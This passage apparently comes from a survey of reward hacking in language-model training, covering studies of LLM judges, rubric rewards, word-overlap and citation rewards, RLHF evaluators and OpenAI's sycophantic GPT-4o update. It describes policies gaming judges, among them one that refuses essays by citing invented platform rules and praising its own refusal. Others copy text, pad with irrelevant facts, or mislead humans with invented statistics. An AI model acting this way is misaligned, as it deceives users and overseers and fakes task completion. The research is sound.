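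### How a policy fooled the gold judge

However, when Liu and colleagues read the outputs of the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge, they found that it had stopped doing the tasks. One user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to succeed. The policy's output was a refusal that cited platform rules against such writing. After the refusal came a marker that the answer was finished, then a made-up rule against this request and praise for the refusal. The gold judge treated the rule as genuine and gave the refusal top marks. The researchers inspected more than 100 of the policy's outputs and found the same strategy throughout.

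The judge's prompt already contained rules against such manipulation. The researchers revised the prompt several times to target this trick, but the judge still didn't detect it.

The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had no part in the training. In the second version of Arena-Hard, the Llama policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing prompts, above Gemini 2.5 with 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on the hard prompts, which include software and mathematics problems, but this was still well above the 27.4% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model than an 8B Llama.

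Another Llama policy learned from a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers. The policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts after a statistical correction for style, and 99.2% and 97.2% without it. Its outputs added invented requirements to the user's request and then met them, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own. On the hard prompts, GPT-4.1 is instructed to write its own answer before comparing the two models' answers, but this evidently didn't prevent the mistake.

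The first policy's refusals passed because they led the judge to grade them against a different task, not because they were fluent. They were repetitive and contained no essay. A refusal is of no use to someone who wants an essay, so the outcome almost certainly got worse while the scores from both the training judge and the gold judge rose. This is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. A rising gold score is therefore not enough to show that training is working, and someone has to read the outputs or check them in another way.

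Liu and colleagues conclude that a reasoning judge needs access to the gold judge's reasoning to be effective in training. But the same result could have a less encouraging explanation. A judge that has learned the gold judge's reasoning has probably learned its weaknesses too, so both are likely to overrate the same answers. Judges trained without that reasoning may have different weaknesses, and a policy that exploits those would score badly with the gold judge. Human ratings of the policies' answers could help decide between the two explanations, but the experiment had none.

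It is also unclear how general the trick is. The policies trained from the Qwen models did worse on Arena-Hard. Because gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI, they may share a weakness that other developers' models lack.

### Which flaw a policy finds first

The researchers found the invented rules by reading outputs after the run had finished. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested whether a developer could predict before training which of a judge's flaws a policy will exploit.

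The judges compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with a reference answer. Six of the seven judges were measured on a policy's ordinary answers, and their balanced accuracy was between 0.93 and 0.99. But most of the judges accepted some answers that contained no mathematics, such as a bare claim to be correct.

Training can reinforce such an answer only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply the two rates to get what they call exposure, the number of undeserved rewards to expect at each step:

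exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the flaw × share of those the judge accepts

The training runs used 256 answers per step. Suppose 4% of a policy's answers have flaw A, which the judge accepts 60% of the time, and 1% have flaw B, which it accepts 90% of the time. Flaw A then earns about 6.1 undeserved rewards per step and flaw B about 2.3, so the policy will probably learn to exploit flaw A first, even though the judge is more likely to accept an answer with flaw B.

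The researchers found only 19 such answers in 174,760 responses that the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced by itself. Before the main training, they therefore took 2,000 of its correct answers, replaced about a quarter with flawed ones, and fine-tuned it on the resulting set. Each of the 14 types of flaw made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They rotated these rates between runs so that a flaw's frequency did not depend on how readily the judges accepted it.

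The policy learned to exploit a flaw in 12 of the 33 runs that started this way. The first flaw it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six and the highest frequency in only two. In six further runs, the researchers planted two flaws, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that one flaw had higher exposure and the other had either a higher acceptance rate or a higher frequency. The policy exploited the flaw with higher exposure first in all six runs.

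Exposure had a smaller advantage over the acceptance rate alone at predicting whether the policy would exploit a given flaw at all, with an AUC of 0.974 against 0.937. A judge's overall accuracy did not help predict exploitation. On hard problems, the policy exploited a judge with 0.979 accuracy in all three runs, but exploited a closely related judge with 0.933 accuracy in only one of three.

All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the starting policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. There were none in the 12 runs on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems and nearly two thirds of those to easy ones. Under GRPO, an undeserved pass on a hard problem therefore got about 2.6 times the advantage of one on an easy problem. This could explain why exploitation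 occurred only on hard problems, but the two sets of problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not be the only reason.

Exposure predicts only which flaw the policy exploits first. Once most responses in a group share a flaw, their reward is close to the group's average, so training reinforces that flaw little further. If the policy still produces another flaw that the judge accepts more often, that flaw can then replace the first. This happened in three of the four two-flaw runs in which the more common flaw had dominated at first.

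The researchers repeated two runs with a rule that blocked the flaw the policy had first exploited. The policy then exploited a different flaw, only 10 and 20 steps later than it had exploited the first one in the original runs.

This evidence comes from one small policy and 14 known flaws whose frequencies the researchers had deliberately raised. In three control runs without planted flaws, the policy exploited nothing in 300 steps. The study is therefore good evidence about which flaw dominates when a policy already produces several, but weak evidence about how often an ordinary model would start exploiting one. A larger model may also find tricks that nobody has listed. A list of known tricks could easily have missed the invented rules in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

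All the judges in this study had the correct answer, so a reference alone does not protect a judge used in training. Krumdick and colleagues found that references helped judges tell right answers from wrong ones, but the answers in their study were genuine attempts. The judges here failed on answers that contained no attempt at the problem. A newer judge may still fail this way. Of two models released in 2026, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted one type of empty answer on 84.7% of the problems, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted no type on more than 1.5%.

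### Rubrics as rewards

Many questions have no reference answer, and for these developers increasingly use rubric-based training. Each prompt comes with its own list of weighted criteria. An LLM judge decides which of them an answer meets, and the reward is

reward = weight of the criteria met / total weight

Suppose a medical question has three criteria: advising the patient to see a doctor within two days (weight 5), naming a side effect (weight 3) and using clear headings (weight 2). An answer that gives the advice under clear headings but omits the side effect gets 0.7.

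Training against a judge that grades by rubric can fail in two ways. The judge may mark a criterion as met when it isn't, or the rubric may leave out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured both in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or gpt-oss-120b as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers by the same rubrics. The panel agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 76% to 83% of criteria and with gpt-oss-120b on 92%.

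Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria the training judge had newly started to credit were rejected by all three panel members. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. By the end, according to the panel, the policy's answers did not meet most of the criteria for which it was newly getting credit. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the share was between 15% and 28% and did not trend upwards.

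Liu and colleagues' policy fooled this same model when it served as the gold judge. Specific criteria may have made the model harder to fool here, or this policy may never have found the trick.

The two judges made much the same kinds of mistakes, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. They gave credit when an answer covered only some parts of a criterion, implied a claim without stating it, or was on the right topic but didn't provide what the criterion asked for. Each kind accounted for roughly a third of the wrong credits, and the proportions barely changed during training. The policy was mostly exploiting the same weaknesses more often, rather than finding new ones.

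A better judge does not help when the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b with the model it started from. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when judging without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

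The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, while less than 9% was for being correct or leaving out unwanted material. Listing every way an answer could mislead is much harder than listing what a good answer should mention. As training went on, the answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

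Conciseness fell the most, so the judges without a rubric may have been reacting partly to length. But they also rated the answers less correct, which length alone doesn't explain. The evidence for the cause is only correlational, because the researchers did not retrain the policy with a more balanced rubric. They also ran each configuration once, and all the judges were language models.

### Adding a known bias to the judge

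A real judge has many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which of them a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a single known bias to the reward:

reward = rubric score + 0.5 if the answer has the favoured feature

The feature was self-praise, certain words, a tone of blessing or a particular format, depending on the run. The researchers tested each feature on two datasets, training Qwen3-4B to follow instructions on one and answer health questions on the other. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were the blessing tone on the instruction tasks and the format on the health questions, possibly because the policy rarely produced those features there.

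The exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478, and earlier for features that were relatively more common in good answers than in poor ones at the start of training. Self-praise was more common in poor answers and took longest to emerge on both datasets. This complements Lyu and colleagues' finding. Rewarding good answers also makes the features that tend to accompany them more common, so the exposure of those features rises even before the policy has learned anything about the bonus.

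The damage was sometimes large. On HealthBench, the policy trained without a bonus improved from 42.8 to 47.4, while the one trained with the self-praise bonus fell to 36.1. The self-praise bonus also lowered the score on a test of instruction following from 31.7 to 23.7. Yet the policy trained with it scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 10.3 for the starting model and 8.5 for the policy trained without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard's LLM judge may share the preferences that the policy had learned to satisfy. The differences on Arena-Hard are small and come from single runs, but a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have missed the declines on the other two tests.

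Because the bonus is artificial, the experiment cannot show how strong real judges' biases are. The "clean" score also comes from a judge, so it may have biases that the experiment didn't measure.

### Changing the rubric during training

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcuts at every training step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested making the rubric less predictable by randomly removing 30% to 50% of each prompt's criteria at each step, before calculating the reward. All the answers in a group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

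The training judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the gold judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much. On hard medical questions from HealthBench, the gold score of an 8B policy trained with the full rubric peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

Removing half of the criteria at each step reduced the decline. Between steps 400 and 600, the gold score averaged 30.1% on the medical questions and 57.4% on the science questions, compared with 28.2% and 50.4% for the full rubric. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points for the full rubric. On the medical questions, the best score during training was about the same with or without removing criteria, so the method mainly helps developers who train for too long.

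Random removal works less well when several criteria reward much the same thing. If two criteria both reward clear organisation and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, both are absent in only a quarter of the steps, and in the rest a neat template still earns credit. Removing similar criteria together makes both absent in half the steps, and this gave higher gold scores in the experiments. Yang and colleagues also tried the opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria on which the policy's answers differed most. The average gold score on the medical questions was then 27.0%, lower than with the ordinary rubric. They ran each condition only once, so a difference this small could be chance.

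The full-rubric policy's late answers were mostly repeated headings and lists of placeholders. On the science questions, all of them reached the length limit. This makes it more likely that the falling gold score reflected a real loss of quality. It also suggests that a developer could have caught the problem by reading a few outputs.

*RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faults in the rubric before training starts, which a developer could combine with dropout. A developer could also stop training before the decline. The training judge's score doesn't show when to stop, because it keeps rising, and running a panel of stronger judges at every checkpoint is expensive.

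Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, have it write answers, and measure how much less likely it is to write the same answers without the rubric. The gap narrows as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four of their main runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a developer who stopped at the narrowest gap would have stopped well before the end of the run. But the signal cannot detect a fault in the rubric. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the gap kept narrowing until the final checkpoint, even though the judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model to that checkpoint.

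## Rewards built from surface features

Calling an LLM judge for every answer in a training run can be slow and expensive, so some developers calculate the reward with a formula instead. The formula might count the words an answer shares with its source, the claims that a search supports, or the court cases the answer cites. In ordinary writing, these features tend to accompany good work. An accurate answer usually repeats some of its source's wording, and a careful legal opinion usually cites cases. But a model trained on such a reward can learn to produce these features without writing good answers.

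The invented rules that fooled gpt-oss-120b would have no effect on a word count, but the count rises just as much when the text never answers the question.

### How a faithfulness score works

In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model, which bases its answer on them. An answer is *faithful* if the passages support what it says. RAGAS, a software library for evaluating RAG systems, has a language model split the answer into statements and check each one against the passages:

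faithfulness = supported statements / all statements

This score is *reference-free* because it needs no correct answer for comparison, although the judge is still grounded in the passages.

Suppose a user asks whether a drug lowers blood pressure, and the system retrieves a trial report. A correct answer with four statements gets 0.75 if one of them is background knowledge missing from the report. Five sentences about patient recruitment, copied from the report, get 1.0 even though they don't answer the question. The system may also have retrieved the wrong passage. *Automated Call for Action* (2026), which describes a screening system for environmental law enforcement, notes that a report can count as faithful even if it cites a condition the system retrieved by mistake.

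*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tested RAGAS on 20 hand-labelled responses. None got a perfect score, not even the five the author judged free of unsupported claims. RAGAS counted anything absent from the supplied text as unsupported, including advice, arithmetic on supplied figures and the sentence "I don't have that information". RAGAS is designed to do this, but training on such a score would discourage honest admissions of ignorance and encourage copying.

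Some systems calculate faithfulness without a judge. *A Tool for Anonymized Clinical Knowledge Retrieval and Speaker Interaction Analysis* (2026) uses this formula:

faithfulness = 0.6 × similarity + 0.4 × word overlap

Similarity compares numerical representations of the answer and the closest passage. Word overlap is the number of distinct words the two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either. If a passage has 40 distinct words and a correct answer uses six of them plus two others, the overlap is 6/42, or 0.14. If the similarity is 0.7, the answer scores 0.48, while a copy of the whole passage scores 1.0. The tool only displays this score on a dashboard, so the score doesn't push its answers towards copying.

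### Training on word overlap

In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained RAG models using GRPO and GDPO, a GRPO variant for combining several rewards. The rewards were word-based formulas that take little compute and serve as proxies for the criteria reference-free judges score. Some of the resulting policies copied heavily from the retrieved text.

Nagori then tested the policies on PubMedQA, a benchmark of yes, no or maybe questions about biomedical papers. Policies trained with the pipeline's own trainer averaged 0.21 accuracy, compared with 0.51 for the base model. The scoring counted only answers that a policy stated itself, so a copied sentence containing the conclusion presumably earned nothing. Random guessing among the three options would score about 0.33, which suggests that many answers were missing rather than wrong. Across twelve retrained policies, those that copied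 more tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.74.

Accuracy fell when policies copied text instead of answering. Policies that answered first and then copied still gave their answer, but with clutter after it. Some policies also repeated the question inside a tag, presumably because this increased the overlap with the question's wording, and this did not reduce accuracy.

A reference-free judge would have been a poor safeguard, since Nagori expects it to rate the copied outputs as highly faithful. RAGAS also returned no faithfulness score for 28% to 41% of the answers from policies that copied heavily, compared with 4% to 7% of the base model's answers to the same questions. This may be because the score is undefined when RAGAS's first step finds no statements to check. Missing scores can hide many bad answers. If 65 of 100 answers average 0.95 and the other 35 have no score,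 the reported average is 0.95, but counting the missing scores as zero would lower it to 0.62.

A capped penalty for bad formatting, a common remedy, made the copying worse. Nagori tested the penalty and a cleaning step in all four combinations, with six matched random seeds. The copy rate was 0.99 with the penalty and 0.27 with cleaning alone. Text from a published paper is already tidy, so copying may have been an easy way to avoid the penalty.

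The repeated seeds make this stronger evidence than a single training run would. Copying also appeared in three model families, on a general-domain benchmark and under every tested weighting that rewarded overlap with the passages. The policies copied just as reliably on papers published after the models' training data ended, so they weren't just reproducing papers they had memorised. The fall in accuracy to 0.21 is a less general result, because it is an average for policies from one trainer on one benchmark.

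### Checking each sentence

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, used a reward much closer to a judge's faithfulness score. A small checker model decides whether the passages support each sentence, and the reward is the share of sentences it accepts. Copying raises this reward too. If the checker accepts a share *s*₁ of the sentences the policy writes itself and a share *s*₂ of those it copies, and a share *ρ* of all its sentences are copies, then

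reward = *s*₁ + *ρ*(*s*₂ − *s*₁)

If the checker accepts 80% of the policy's own sentences and 98% of the copied ones, raising the copied share from 30% to 80% lifts the reward from 0.85 to 0.94 without making the policy's own sentences more reliable. A better checker would not remove this incentive, because copied sentences are more often supported. Human annotators of the RAGTruth answers found that 1.9% of copied sentences were unsupported, compared with 12.2% of those a model had written itself.

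The table shows what happened when Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward. The test questions come from ASQA, a dataset of questions that need long answers. Exact match measures how often the expected short answers appear in the text.

| Training | Reward | Words copied | Length in words | Questions refused | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
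| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

With plain GRPO, the policy copied more and wrote much less. A 14-word answer can include few of the expected facts, which probably explains much of the drop in exact match, but the reader still doesn't get those facts.

The KL penalty kept copying near its original level, but refusals more than doubled. With a penalty for copying, the policy refused most questions, and 67.4% of its sentences added nothing to what the question already implied, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Such a sentence counts as supported and contains no copied passage, so it earns the reward and avoids the penalty.

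### True claims about something else

A claim can also be true, supported and irrelevant. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, reran five methods for making language models more accurate. One of them, FactGRPO, breaks a long answer into claims and looks for evidence for each. If the answer contains *T* claims and the evidence supports *S* of them, then

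reward = *S*/(1 + *T*) + λ₁ log(1 + *S*) + λ₂ × relevance

The first term rewards precision and the second rewards detail, though the released configuration sets λ₁ to zero. The reward combines a formula based on a model's verdicts about individual claims with a relevance score that an LLM judge gives the whole answer.

Suppose a biography of a chemist makes ten claims, six of them supported. The first term is 6/11, or 0.55. The model then adds ten well-documented facts about the city where she was born, and the term rises to 16/21, or 0.76. The biography still has its four unsupported claims and contains no new information about her work. The relevance score should fall, but Amatya and colleagues found that relevance contributes little to the reward.

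The formula also shows when padding raises the expected reward. Adding one claim with a probability *q* of being supported changes the expected value of the first term from *S*/(1 + *T*) to (*S* + *q*)/(2 + *T*), which is an increase whenever *q* is greater than *S*/(1 + *T*). For the original biography, any claim with a better than 55% chance of support raises the expected reward. A safe fact about a famous city is more likely to exceed that threshold than a specific claim about an obscure chemist.

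In the rerun, biographies with more supported but irrelevant claims got higher rewards, but this doesn't show that training taught the policy to add such claims. Among the methods that produced long answers, the share of biographies containing them ranged from 36% to 46%, and FactGRPO's share was 36%. FactGRPO's biographies also averaged 25.4 claims, fewer than the untrained model's 27.6.

Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered FactGRPO's precision less than the untrained model's on biographies (4.1 points versus 6.8), but more on a set of general factual instructions (15.3 points versus 12.7). These drops are probably too large, because the filter was right about only 55% of the removed claims that two human annotators had both judged.

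The rerun used about a tenth of the published amount of training and the reward stayed flat, so it doesn't show whether a longer run would exploit the loophole. FactGRPO's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 41.6% to 23.1%, but almost all of the drop happened during supervised training, before the reward was used.

### The look of a legal opinion

A reward can also leave out the truth of an answer altogether. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, using this reward:

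reward = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal terms + 0.3 × length

They expressed each quantity in standard deviations from the untrained model's average, capped at three in either direction. The prompt told the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", but the reward did not depend on whether it did. The table gives the results on 320 test questions.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
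| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Responses with an answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, of all responses | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Correct, of those with an answer | 55.6% | 65.7% |

Missing answers account for the whole fall in accuracy. Accuracy appeared to improve among responses that gave an answer, but that result is based on about 35 responses. On a smaller test set, accuracy among such responses fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, or one correct answer out of five. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the model's legal reasoning got better or worse.

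Sahoo and Shenk argue that a policy that never commits to an answer is optimal under this reward. But a reward that ignores the final line favors omitting it only if the line takes up space or makes the response shorter. Here it did take up space, because the length reward kept rising up to about 308 words, more than the 256-token limit allowed. Responses grew until they filled that limit, which would cut off an answer placed at the end. They accept that they cannot yet distinguish truncation from a learned habit of not answering. Testing the same model with a larger limit would help, as would more than one training run.

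The study also proposes three diagnostics for detecting reward hacking. One of them, the Confidence Theater Score, rates how lawyerly a response looks, from 0 to 1, using the same three features as the reward. It rose from 0.836 to 0.982. Length dominates the calculation, so once nearly every response filled the token limit, nearly all of them scored close to 1, and the score could no longer help identify the bad ones.

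The Citation Plausibility Rate is the share of a response's citations that have a believable form. For example, the year and page number must fall within a normal range, and each party's name must have at least three letters. The rate does not measure whether a case exists or supports the argument. The audit found 12 case names in the trained model's responses, and all of them passed. One of them, "Boxx v. Long", appeared five times, and the researchers took it to be a memorised pattern.

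The Regret Gap compares the reward used in training with a "true reward" of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a missing one:

gap = gain in training reward − α × gain in true reward

The constant α puts the two rewards on the same scale. Sahoo and Shenk estimate it from the first tenth of training, assuming that both rewards move together during that period. The gap reached 1.10 by the end of training, which correctly signals a problem. But the assumption looks doubtful, because accuracy on the smaller test set fell from 50% to 33% within that first tenth while the training reward rose.

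The true reward also changes little when answers go missing if the model is close to guessing. Before training, 50.0% of responses were correct and 40.0% were wrong, so the average reward was 0.10. After training, 7.2% were correct and 3.7% were wrong, so the average was about 0.04. A developer would have noticed the collapse much sooner by counting how many responses contained an answer.

### Changing what earns credit

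Sahoo and Shenk suggest adding correctness to the reward, but its weight would have to be large. A bare "Answer: Yes" scores about −1.1 under their formula, while responses late in training averaged about 1.0. A correct short answer would therefore need a bonus of more than 2 points to match that average. They also suggest putting the answer first, limiting the length reward to what fits, and counting only citations found in a database of cases. These changes are sensible, but the study did not test them.

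Pham and colleagues tested a new reward that credits a sentence only if the policy wrote it itself, it adds information that isn't in the question, and the passages support it. The method also compares individual sentences instead of whole answers. Ordinary GRPO gives every sentence the advantage of the answer it appears in, so it reinforces copied sentences almost as often as supported sentences that the policy wrote itself.

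Across four models and five datasets, the method reduced the share of the policy's self-written sentences that were unsupported by a median of 38% and increased the number that were supported by a median of 46%. Checkers not used in training made both measurements, and human annotators confirmed the drop in unsupported sentences. However, two LLM judges that compared whole answers rated the trained model's about as good as the untrained model's. The rule against copying also means that a quotation gets no reward, even when the user needs the exact wording of a contract or a dosage instruction.

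## Human raters and preference leaderboards

Pham and colleagues relied on human annotators to confirm their result, and studies of LLM judges usually treat human ratings as the standard to meet, but people reward style too. *Style Over Substance* (2025) compared crowd workers, experts and language models as raters, and found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. When raters scored each quality separately, the language models' evaluations improved significantly, especially on factual accuracy, but the crowd workers' evaluations did not.

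That bias existed before anyone optimised against it. Training on human approval may make it worse, but the best-known experiment on this question is now disputed.

### Training for human approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a language model against a reward model that predicts people's ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) tests whether this training makes people worse at spotting wrong answers. It uses two tasks with known correct answers, so the researchers could compare people's verdicts with the truth before and after the model was trained.

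In the first task, QuALITY, the model reads a question about a long passage, picks one of two answers and argues for it. The 35 evaluators, all experienced readers, saw the passage and the argument and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, APPS, the model writes a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and they could run it and write tests. Each evaluation covered 250 questions.

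Wen and colleagues tried two reward models on QuALITY. One imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments. The other learned general preferences from the votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare chatbots' answers. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This rule imitated their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

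| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False passes, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After training, people approved more of the model's outputs, but the outputs were correct barely more often. The abstract reports that the rate of false passes rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS. These figures are percentage points, and the relative increases are 59% and 62%. After the model's task-specific training, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

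The evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model was trained. On QuALITY they used the full three minutes with both models, and on APPS they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. One QuALITY question asks what redirecting funds to open-access journals would do. The trained model defended the wrong answer with invented statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing. In a programming example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but usually failed the first test people gave it. The trained model also wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer helper functions.

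Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, but it doesn't show whether the reward was realistic.

### A dispute about the set-up

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that it is not. When they reran the original experiment's code on QuALITY, they got the same pattern of rising reward and slightly falling accuracy. But the trained model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

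The code cut each story to its first few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues checked the shortened stories with GPT-4o, which judged that between 86% and 89% of them no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The policy could rarely work out the right answer. The reward model judged arguments without any of the story, so it could reward them for sounding convincing but not for being true. On APPS, the code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to check.

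Chandna and colleagues corrected one of the three experiments, the one that used QuALITY with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, which required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1. They also had the policy reason before answering and gave the reward model a more detailed prompt. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

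They then cut the stories again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text explains why the policy could not learn to answer correctly. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which conflicts with their summary's claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking. The new model or the new prompts must have played a part, but the researchers did not test these separately.

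They also did not repeat the human evaluation. A model that is right 72% of the time may still have become better at making the 28% of its answers that are wrong sound convincing, and only new human judgments could show whether it has.

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions. They would also be somewhat surprised if the faults they found explained most of the programming result.

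The version Chandna and colleagues posted in December 2025 includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who say that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. They say they withheld the long passage from the reward model to imitate weak supervision, because people with little time cannot check a long passage either. They add that widely used training software commonly shortens inputs, and that they never prompted, fine-tuned or explicitly rewarded the model to deceive anyone. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper mentions none of these choices and calls its training pipeline standard.

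The reply is reasonable about the reward model but less convincing about the policy. Withholding the story from the reward model resembles hurried supervision. But it is nearly impossible for the policy to succeed honestly without seeing most of the story, and a developer who noticed this would normally fix it.

The human measurements are still valid. They show that a model trained against a reward that cannot check its claims may learn arguments that also fool people, even when those people have the source. However, the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, several times what most people can read in three minutes. The experiment is weak evidence about how often RLHF has this effect when both models get the material they need. The criticism applies less to the programming result, because most of the problem descriptions were complete and the reward came from running real tests. But that experiment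 used only ten evaluators, and the increase in their error rates was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.049).

### An update that users liked

In one commercial case, the approval came from users instead of paid evaluators. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

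According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including changes to memory and the use of newer training data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. Its offline evaluations, which cover mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group given the new model with those of other users, people seemed to like the new model. Some of the expert testers who try each model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though their concerns were mostly about tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers'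 doubts against the users' approval and released the update, a decision it now calls wrong.

The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both used some of the same information. The test compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use. A model that had learned to earn a thumbs-up by agreeing with people would do well on all of these. Kovacs and colleagues found much the same problem in translation, where translations chosen using one metric also scored well on a second, similar metric.

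This is good evidence that measures of approval can miss a harmful change. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs-up reward caused the change, because OpenAI altered several things at once, calls its explanation an early assessment, and has published no experiment that separates their effects. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight, and block a release over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

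### How votes become a rating

Public leaderboards also turn approval into a score, and developers have commercial reasons to raise it. The best known is Chatbot Arena, whose methods Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) introduced. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one or declares a tie. The site started as an academic project, and its operators have since used the names LMSYS, LMArena and Arena.

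A model's share of wins would be a misleading score, because some models face stronger opponents than others. The site therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every model a rating and predicts each vote from the difference between two ratings. On the site's scale,

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

A program finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Two models with equal ratings should each win half the time. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of votes, and a lead of 17 points means winning 52.4%. If A is 100 points above B and B is 100 points above C, the formula predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time, even if no rater has compared the two directly.

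This prediction assumes that preferences are consistent, so that a model that beats B also tends to beat the models B beats. The method also needs a chain of comparisons linking every pair of models, and votes that fairly represent each model's performance.

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) searched for the votes whose removal would change a leaderboard's ranking most, and found that removing a very small fraction of all votes could reorder the leading models. Removing the same number at random would change the ranking much less. Still, a lead of a few points is weak evidence that the first-placed model is better.

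### Adjusting for length and style

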